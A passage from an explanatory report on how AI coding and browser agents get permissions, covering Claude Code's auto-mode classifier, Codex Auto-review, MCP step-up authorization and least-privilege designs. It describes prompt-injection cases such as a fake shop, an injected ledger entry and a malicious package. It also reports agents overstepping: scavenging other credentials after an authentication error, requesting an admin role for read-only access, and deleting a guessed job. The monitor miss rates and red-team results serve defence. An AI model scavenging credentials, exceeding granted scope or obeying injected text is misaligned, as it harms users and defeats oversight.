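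A model can make that judgement. Xiang and colleagues would show it a structured record instead of raw web pages, which limits how injected text can affect it. They would still use ordinary code for everything that rules can cover, and they accept that relying on a model gives up a formal guarantee. They aim to make simple attacks fail and successful ones take a lot of effort. Chrome follows this approach closely, and Claude Code's auto mode also restricts what its judging model sees.

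A site can be relevant to the task without being legitimate. Suppose the comment below the recipe recommends a fake grocery shop. A gate that receives only the request and the shop's origin would classify the shop as relevant and couldn't distinguish it from a small, honest one. The attacker could also influence the gate's decision by choosing a hostname that sounds trustworthy.

Giving the gate the shop's page as input would add only limited protection, because the attacker wrote the page too. Iqbal cites a test in which Perplexity's Comet browser was asked to buy a watch from a convincing fake Walmart store. Although Comet could read the store's page, it sometimes entered the user's saved card details and completed the purchase without asking.

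Evidence that the site's owner can't easily forge would be more useful. Chromium's code already has rules for refusing numeric IP addresses and domains that imitate well-known ones. Google could also give the gate a domain's age or number of users. These facts fit Xiang and colleagues' recommendation because they are structured and don't come from the page. But using them would favour large, established shops over new ones.

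Hiding page text from the gate is a bigger drawback when a safe site leads to another safe site with an unfamiliar name. A shop may explain on its checkout page that a separate company handles payments, but the gate can't read that page. If the gate refuses the payment site, the user can't finish the order. But if it accepts any site that an approved page links to, whoever writes that page can widen the agent's permissions. A structured record showing that the new site appeared after the agent pressed "checkout" at an approved shop would help when the shop is safe, but a compromised shop could produce the same record.

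Iqbal measured a similar trade-off for a planner that sees only one element of a page at a time. An ordinary planner let through 73.1% of attacks. The restricted planner let through 12.8%, and each of those could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The restriction disrupted 3.7% of tasks. These results suggest that a planner can work with a narrow view without disrupting many tasks, but choosing an element on a page is easier than judging an unknown website. For a site the gate can't judge, Chrome could ask the user, who can look at the page and may already know the shop.

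## How Claude Code's auto mode approves actions in place of the user

Passing hard cases to the user helps only if the user reads the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second language model, the classifier, which reviews actions before they run.

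### How closely people read approval prompts

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands from a coding agent are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve them too. But Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and only 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that they review plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

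Users' settings show that, without a classifier, many developers would let the agent act with no review rather than check its actions carefully. An allow rule in Claude Code approves matching commands in advance, and by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. (It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.) A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all the checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

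To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only six that the testers refused, and both allowed the remaining 110. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

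The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than developers at work. That makes 13.6% a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands real users stop. The decline over a session is more convincing, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Using clearly dangerous commands also favours the classifier, which has more trouble deciding whether a user asked for something. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

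### The rollout

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this on 12 November.

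Scripted runs with no person present start in Manual mode instead, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for Pro, Max and Team customers in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

### Which actions the classifier reviews

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers. Reading and searching files normally needs no review, and neither does a command that matches a narrow allow rule, such as one for a particular test. Edits to files in the project folder also need no review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

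Anthropic states that Claude Code still checks the user's deny rules, which forbid matching commands, before it consults the classifier. But auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because otherwise the riskiest commands would never reach the classifier.

The classifier can also grant network access. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox have none by default, so the agent lists the hosts that a command needs. The classifier reviews the list together with the command, and if it approves, the agent's permissions widen to include those hosts for that command only.

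Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the classifier outputs a yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the result is to block the action, the classifier processes the same input again with reasoning, and this second result can reverse the first. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage adds little time or computation overall.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls, so that neither the agent's reasoning nor text on a web page can persuade the classifier to approve an action. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When it saw only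 the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A developer working in somebody else's repository should still check the CLAUDE.md file, since an outsider may have written it.

The agent itself does read tool results, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injected instruction. The classifier also reviews any task the agent delegates to a helper agent. Within the helper's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so without this review, a task the user never asked for would look authorised.

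### What counts as the user's consent

The classifier's instructions are to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if it would help with the user's goal.

Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that met an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking for the access it lacked, it began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials, which might have been issued for a different task. Auto mode is designed to block this search. The classifier never sees the authentication error, which is in a tool result, but it can block the search without it because the user didn't mention other credentials in the request and the default rules forbid scanning for usable ones. The agent then has to find another way or ask the user for access.

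In another internal case, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the call because the role would have granted far more access than the user had requested. The comparison was fairly easy because the user had specified the level of access and the agent had named the role in its call. Narrower credentials would also have prevented the mistake.

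Vague requests are harder for the classifier to judge. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, picked the closest match by name and tried to delete it. The classifier can't read the list of jobs, so it can't check whether the agent chose correctly or made the name up. Under the strict rule, it blocks the deletion because the user never named the job.

A user can lift most blocks by giving permission in the conversation. According to Anthropic, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a user who allows a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared code branch, must also name the branch. Permission normally covers one action. Users can also state a restriction, such as no deployment before a review, and the classifier will enforce it until they lift it. But the classifier rereads the conversation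 each time, so the restriction can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

Hard denials apply whatever the user says. The main one covers sending code or secrets to an outside party, and an organisation can add its own. A user who wants to send code or secrets anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A hard denial still depends on the classifier recognising the action, unlike a deny rule, which ordinary software enforces.

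Auto mode gives weight to the user's messages, so it matters who wrote them. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, put instructions to make particular tool calls in the user's input, and auto mode allowed every call. That is reasonable if the user wrote the instructions, but auto mode may give the same authority to text the user pasted in.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the agent and instructs it to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. A mistaken block therefore usually requires one retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. These limits make it harder for a compromised agent to try variations until one gets through.

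This protection is weaker when there is no user to ask. At launch, Claude Code ended a scripted run that reached the limit. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Scripted runs don't start in auto mode by default, so this change affects only those where a developer has turned it on.

### Error rates and mistaken consent

Anthropic published error rates for the version it launched in March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. The overeager actions in the table come from real sessions in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

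| Test set | Error counted | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cuts mistaken blocks from about one action in 12 to one in 250, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the quick check had stopped. Anthropic accepted this because a tool that constantly blocks ordinary work would push users back towards skipping the checks. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

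In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user told the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change made the results worse overall.

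Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the user would do without auto mode. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for people who skip the checks and arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

### Tests with vague requests

If the main weakness is mistaken consent, vague requests should produce many more errors. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested this in April with 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, and delete old code branches or stored files. Some requests named the target, while others were as vague as "those stale items could use attention". An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to touch.

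Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Ji and colleagues stress that this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made the requests ambiguous and placed forbidden targets close to permitted ones.

Part of the problem was the tier of actions that skips the classifier, which includes file edits in the project folder. The test kept its records of jobs and stored files there, and the agent edited those records directly when it couldn't find the proper command. File edits made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Few real projects keep live operational records in that folder, so this gap probably matters less elsewhere. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

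In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests in November with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), while Qwen Code's checker approved 80% and OpenAI Codex's approved 93%. Claude Code also blocked 37% of authorised actions, not significantly different from the 46% of out-of-scope actions it blocked, so there is little sign that it distinguished authorised from out-of-scope actions on these requests.

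The checkers often lacked the information needed to judge an action correctly. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. One user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. Anthropic's strict rule should still have led the classifier to block a deletion when the agent had picked the target itself, though it would also have blocked many permitted deletions. The classifier seems to have applied the rule inconsistently.

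Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted owner, environment and software component to each request. On the same actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its mistaken blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Switching to a stronger checking model did not produce a similar improvement.

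A clear statement of scope therefore helps both the agent and its reviewer. But the researchers took the statements from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the relevant boundaries before the agent starts, and the difficulty of doing so is what led to mid-task decisions. Asking the user one question about scope might still be better than asking for approval of every command, but the researchers didn't measure how often the agent would need to ask.

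The experiment also measured how withholding tool results affects a checker's accuracy. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. Nine models acting as checkers on the same test missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they had the scope statement but no tool results, and 4% when they had the results. None of those results contained an attack, so the test doesn't show how many new errors injected text would cause.

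### Real sessions and red-teaming

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

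This comparison is observational, so it is consistent with auto mode being safer but doesn't establish it. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Manual sessions may therefore include more dangerous work, which would raise their rate of harm even if people reviewed it well. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the safety systems may flag manual and auto mode sessions for different reasons.

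Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Among the attacks Apollo kept secret from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore extended to attacks Anthropic had not seen.

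### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a fixed boundary. It works in a sandbox that by default lets it read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent reviews only requests to cross this boundary, such as reaching a website or editing a file elsewhere. OpenAI describes this as changing the reviewer, not granting permission. An approval allows one action but doesn't enlarge the sandbox. The user is the reviewer by default, so a user or company has to turn Auto-review on.

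In a typical set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection.

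Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer reads tool results and can look things up. This helps it identify who owns a job but also exposes it to injected text. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again.

Codex also weighs consent against harm. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that Auto-review can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has clearly authorised. When Yang and colleagues stated the scope, Auto-review correctly rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because the action was small or reversible. A user who has ruled out an action would probably expect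 Auto-review to block it even if the damage is easy to repair.

Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026, under prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

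These results are better evidence about the agents than about their reviewers. With the permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the review and the sandbox together prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both products have changed since.

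### Predicting what a particular user would allow

Both products apply much the same standard to everyone, apart from rules that users or companies add. But people differ in what they are willing to share, and a reviewer could try to learn an individual's preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this with 205 online participants in the United States, who imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share data with tools such as a travel booking service or a tax program.

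Each participant answered 20 permission questions by choosing to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need. Participants often shared too much. When they wrongly believed the task needed the data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time.

Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these decisions. One part learns from people who made similar choices. Its more confident predictions go to a language model, along with the user's past decisions, age group and attitudes to privacy. The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only if very confident, but it covered just 25.9% of decisions and would leave the rest to the user.

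The 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because always sharing would have been right for about 69% of the decisions in the test data. Without any of the user's past decisions, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always sharing. History from one to four requests raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. The full model would still have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused. Wu and colleagues also counted only "always" and "never" answers, which made up fewer than half of the total. They excluded answers from people who wanted the assistant to ask again, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

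More fundamentally, the model learns what people allow, which may not be what they should allow. If it learned from Claude Code's users, who approve 97% of prompts, it would learn to approve almost everything. Predicted preferences are more useful for matters of taste, such as whether a music service may see a listening history, than for deciding whether a command is dangerous.

### Can a classifier's judgement replace a policy?

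A common objection to all of these reviewers is that a model's judgement isn't an enforceable policy. Progent and Trident let ordinary software check in advance what the rules allow. Nobody can check a classifier this way, and it may decide the same case differently from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it approved 13, then 10, then 16. Both companies accept this objection. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems like Auto-review to provide firm guarantees.

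A classifier is useful partly because the enforceable policies people write are often very loose. For example, a rule that allows every Python command can be fully enforced but stops almost nothing. Fixed rules also can't express whether a cloud role fits a request for billing access. These are good reasons to add a classifier, but they don't justify removing the limits around it.

Some of Anthropic's customers already combine the two. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who use deny rules to forbid the most dangerous commands. At the software company Gusto, one engineer turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Anthropic selected these customers to promote the product, but their caution is sensible.

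Prompt injection strengthens the case for firm limits. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that a classifier is better than constant prompts but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He describes a malicious software package whose test instructions include fetching a second package, which steals data. The command would look like ordinary preparation for a task the user had requested, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise it. He would rather keep the agent away from data and tools that could do harm.

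Giving the debugging agent credentials that don't cover the payroll database would protect the database even if the classifier made a mistake. But such narrow credentials may not cover the production log either, and the classifier can't issue new ones.

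## Asking an authorization server for more access mid-task

An agent can start with narrow credentials and get wider ones when it needs them. Many web services already support this for ordinary apps through a standard called OAuth. An authorization server gives the app an access token, a string that the app attaches to each request. The token has an expiry time and one or more scopes, which are names for kinds of access, such as "files:read". The service that holds the data checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired, and that its scopes cover the request.

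The service has to make this check even if the agent's own software already checks every call. Progent, Trident and auto mode can stop only the calls that pass through them, and a script the agent writes may reach the service by another route. The service receives every request, whichever program sent it. But it usually has no information about the rest of the task, such as whether the agent can also send email, so its check can't replace the one on the agent's side.

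### How MCP handles a missing scope

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server offers tools, such as one for reading logs, and an MCP client inside the agent's application calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision, sets out the current rules for tokens. Servers don't have to support authorization, and the rules cover only connections over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's machine takes its credentials from that machine instead.

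When a client requests a token, it must name the server the token is for, and every server must reject tokens meant for another. A token for the company's engineering server therefore won't work on its payroll server.

A server that receives no valid token replies with error 401. If the token is valid but lacks a scope the operation needs, the server should reply with error 403 and list the required scopes. The client can then request a token with those scopes and try again, which MCP calls step-up authorization.

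The basic mechanism is older than the July revision. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) highlights two clarifications that matter for long tasks. When clients ask for more scopes, they should keep those they have already requested. They also now have guidance on getting refresh tokens, which renew access without another login. Other changes protect the client's credentials, including a rule that a client must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

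### The production log, message by message

Suppose the debugging agent's company runs one MCP server for code, tests and logs. The agent starts at 10:00 with a token that lets it read code and run tests. (The scope names and times are invented, and the messages leave out technical fields.) At 10:12 it tries to read the error log of the crashing order service.

```
Call:    read_log, service = orders
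Token:   code:read, tests:run (expires 10:30)
```

When an agent makes a call without the required scope, the server receiving the call refuses it and names the missing scope. MCP lets that server determine the scope from the call's arguments, so if the agent tries to read one log, the server can specify a scope that covers only that log.

```
403 Forbidden
Reason:  insufficient_scope
Needed:  logs.orders:read
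```

The client software now requests a new token from the authorization server. The request should include all the scopes the client has requested so far, plus any the server has just named.

```
Token for:  engineering server
Scopes:     code:read, tests:run, logs.orders:read
```

If the authorization server approves the request, it might issue a token that expires at 10:28. The client repeats the call with the new token, and the agent reads the log. If the server refuses, the client should retry at most a few times before treating the refusal as final.

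At 10:28 the token expires, and the next call returns a 401. The authorization server controls how long tokens last and whether the client gets a refresh token. With a refresh token, the client can obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, so access may continue for days even if each access token lasts only 15 minutes.

Keeping the old scopes prevents the agent from losing access it still needs, but the procedure has no step for dropping the log scope once the agent has finished with the log. If the agent later needs permission to deploy a fix, the client will request the log scope again along with the new one. Over a long session, the token tends to accumulate every scope the agent has needed. Combining the scopes is only a recommendation, so a client could instead get a separate token for the log and let it expire, which would suit a single read better.

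The server's code, not the agent, specifies the missing scope, so text planted in a log can't change the wording of the request. The planted text can still influence which tool the agent calls, and therefore which scope the server specifies. The arrangement also depends on server developers choosing scopes carefully. If the engineering server specified "logs:read" instead of the narrower scope, the client would request access to every log in the company. If the server specifies no scope when a client first connects, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. MCP's designers intend that list to contain only basic scopes, but the server's developer decides what goes in it.

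Some agent software has not offered users this procedure. In February 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the only way to add a scope was to log out and start again. It is hard to tell how common such gaps are now. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* compares 39 public MCP servers with 23 requirements from the July revision, but much of the comparison relies on a scanner that reads only public metadata. The scanner can't show how a server responds to a real token that lacks a scope.

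### The user's consent or the company's rules

In ordinary MCP authorization, the client opens the authorization server's page in a browser, where the user logs in and decides whether to approve the requested scopes. The page usually shows which app is requesting what access, but not the call that prompted the request or the task behind it. The user has to remember that context, and an agent that keeps needing more access will trigger many such pages. An agent that controls the browser could also approve the request itself, as agents did for an outsider's request in Hossen's experiment.

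A company can instead let its identity provider decide, which is the service employees use to log in to work applications, such as Okta. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension in which the employee logs in once and the client keeps proof of the login. To reach an MCP server, the client sends this proof to the identity provider, which applies the company's rules on groups, roles and other conditions. If the rules allow access, the provider issues a signed statement, known as an ID-JAG, for the MCP server's authorization server. The client exchanges the statement for an access token, and the employee sees no consent page. The authorization server still controls the access tokens, as Atlassian notes, so it can apply its own limits.

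For the production log, a rule might give on-call engineers access to the logs of services their team runs. The documentation doesn't describe mid-task requests in detail. Its only guidance is that clients should handle scope errors gracefully, but a client could presumably request a new ID-JAG that includes the log scope. The decision would be quick and wouldn't depend on anything the agent has read or written.

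The rule would also ignore the task. If the engineer may read both the orders log and the payroll log, the rule lets the agent read both, even while it is debugging orders. The identity provider therefore limits the agent to the employee's own access, and something else has to narrow the agent's permissions to fit the task. An administrator can withdraw an employee's access in one place, but a token that the service has already issued would normally work until it expires unless the service checks for withdrawals.

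Companies are starting to use the extension, which the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol declared stable on 18 June 2026, with support from Okta, Anthropic's Claude apps, the editor Visual Studio Code and seven services, including Atlassian and Figma. WorkOS, which sells login software, reported that by August Claude's support also covered Datadog, Notion and Slack. The format of the signed statement is less settled. The IETF's *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (2026) was still a working draft in May.

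### When no user is present

An agent that runs overnight can't wait for someone to approve a consent page. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes an extension in which the client logs in as itself, using either a signed statement or a shared secret. The signed statement is safer because it expires quickly and the signing key never leaves the client, whereas a thief can use a leaked secret until somebody replaces it.

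If such a client gets a 403, it may request the missing scope or abandon the call. The authorization server decides whether to grant the scope based on a policy set by its owner, not by MCP. For example, an owner could let the debugging agent add access to any single service's log for 15 minutes but never a payroll scope. If the owner has only registered the agent for a fixed list of scopes, a request for anything outside the list will fail, however good the reason.

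This part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is much less developed. According to Zuplo, which sells API management software, the extension was still a draft in July 2026 and the official list showed no client supporting it, so it was useful mainly to developers writing their own agents. Existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens, according to the MCP roadmap. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a proposal whose authors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, would let the platform that hosts an agent vouch for it, so that an administrator configures trust in the platform once instead of registering every agent. It has no formal standing as a standard.

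Some requests still need a person, who may not be available. In June 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, adopted a working draft for a reply that means "not yet" and states what is missing. In its example, an agent tries to make a vendor payment above a set limit and receives a reference to the pending request so it can resume later. After a manager approves through the company's usual process, the system checks the policy again before allowing the payment, because conditions may have changed during the wait. An automated system could also give the approval, which would suit the routine log request better than waking a manager.

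### Cloudflare would start a new task

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 design from the network company Cloudflare, argues against widening an agent's permissions during a task. An administrator or an authorized system defines a template for each kind of task. When the task starts, the design combines the template T with what the user may do (U), what the agent service may do (S), and the rules of the data's owner and the organization (R). The outer limit is the access that all four allow:

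C₀ = T ∩ U ∩ S ∩ R.

After that, the limit can shrink but never grow, so C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ and so on. An agent may still use MCP to request a scope it doesn't hold, but only within the current limit. If the template for debugging covers the affected service's log, the agent can start without that scope and add it after tracing the crash to that service. If the template doesn't cover the log, somebody has to authorize a new task, which runs in a fresh isolated environment.

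The limit shrinks when the agent accesses protected data. Silverlock's example is a nightly job that fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. The job is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the software around the agent withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has closed the routes to the processor and its support desk. One ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The original limit allowed support cases, but the current one does not, so the software refuses the call. Network controls separately refuse a direct connection to the same address.

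The same rule could stop the debugging agent from posting to a public issue tracker after it reads the production log. It would also block a legitimate bug report, and the agent couldn't regain the permission, even with a person's approval. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block some legitimate work. The system logs refusals, and if they repeatedly coincide with failed tasks, it can suggest a wider template for future tasks. A policy owner must approve the change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine.

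This strictness suits a reconciliation job that does the same thing every night. Debugging varies more, so each unexpected need could force a restart. A restart gives the approver a natural point to consider the whole task, and the new agent doesn't inherit the old one's context. But the new agent needs some account of what the first one found, and that account could carry over an injected instruction.

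Silverlock presents a reference architecture but reports no measurements of attacks stopped or tasks completed. OAuth standards already cover exchanging a broad credential for a narrower one and tying a token to a cryptographic key. A company would have to build the task templates, the shrinking limit and the coordination between enforcement points itself.

### What AWS enforces and what it advises

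Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* takes a more conventional approach. It combines controls that the cloud platform enforces with practices that customers have to carry out.

| Measure | Effect | Enforced or advised |
|---|---|---|
| Permission boundary | Caps what an agent's role can do, even if someone widens its policy | AWS enforces it once the customer sets it |
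| Session policy | Limits temporary credentials to one task | AWS enforces it once the customer sets it |
| Short sessions | Credentials stop working at expiry | AWS enforces the expiry and advises 15 to 60 minutes |
| Conditions | Allow calls only from certain networks, regions or times | AWS enforces them once the customer sets them |
| Just-in-time access | Adds permissions for one operation, then removes them | Advised; the customer sets up the request process |
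| Quarterly review | Finds permissions that agents no longer use | Advised |

With these measures, the debugging agent's role could have a permission boundary that allows engineering logs and excludes payroll. Its first session would cover only the code. When it needed the log, a small program the company writes could check the request and issue a 15-minute session for that log. AWS would enforce the boundary and the expiry, but the company would have to write the rule for judging the request, which is the difficult part.

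AWS also warns customers not to widen an agent's permissions in response to an access error without investigating whether the access is legitimate. An automatic step-up skips that investigation if the authorization server approves every request. Despite the title, the "dynamic" part of the guidance is mostly advice. AWS lists boundaries that tighten around sensitive data as a desired outcome, but its implementation steps don't include a control like Silverlock's, which tightens when the agent reads such data.

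### A valid token for the wrong purpose

A scope records what the agent may do, but not why. Suppose the debugging agent may read the orders log and post to the company's public issue tracker. An attacker types an instruction into the shop's order form, and the service writes it to the log. The agent reads the instruction, follows it, and posts customer records in a public issue. The agent's token is genuine and both scopes are correct, so the server allows both calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. A token can show that the agent holds a permission without showing that the user delegated this particular action.

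An agent that requests scopes only when it needs them has fewer to misuse, but an injected instruction can also trigger a request. If the instruction tells the agent to read the payroll log, the server will correctly name the payroll scope as the one required, and the user will see a normal consent page. Users accept over 90% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so they may well accept this request too.

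The older a granted scope is, the weaker it is as evidence that the user still consents. WorkOS describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database, using a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The call goes through because MCP's step-up procedure starts only when a scope is missing. A server has no standard way to require a person to confirm the action at the time of the call.

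Scopes are often coarse as well, a limitation of MCP that Zhou and Zhang also note. A company could define one for each log, but with 200 services and three operations it would have 600 scopes, and none of them could express "only the hour before the crash". An existing OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces the short name with a structured description. For the log, it might look like this:

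```
Type:     log access
Action:   read
Service:  orders
Period:   09:00 to 10:00
```

Structured requests would provide much more information for a person or a rule to evaluate, and the server could enforce each field. They aren't part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) yet. In June 2026, the project listed active groups on permissions for individual tools and on structured requests, but neither group had an approved charter. MCP's July revision still uses scope names.

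Another reply is to use a standard called DPoP, which ties the token to a secret key held by the client so a thief who copies the token can't use it. The Model Context Protocol roadmap still lists finalizing DPoP support as future work. DPoP doesn't help against injection, because the agent's own client makes the harmful call with the right key. Silverlock also points out that DPoP's proof covers the type of request and its web address but not the tool's arguments.

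Binding a token to a task restricts the agent further, because a server could reject a token issued for a debugging job if the agent tries to use it for payroll. OAuth's token exchange can record which agent is acting and for whom, but it has no standard way to describe the task. AAuth, a newer draft protocol, includes optional "missions" that could supply one. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) favors extending existing standards over creating new protocols. Extending them would probably make adoption easier for companies that already run OAuth.

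Even a task-bound token would let the agent post customer records in an issue if filing issues is part of debugging. To prevent this, the system has to check the content of the call or remove the permission to file issues once the agent has read the log. Checking each request also doesn't limit how much an agent can access over many requests. An agent could read 50 logs one at a time, each with a new, approved 15-minute token. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this accumulated access as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

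## How elastic least privilege charges temporary access to a budget

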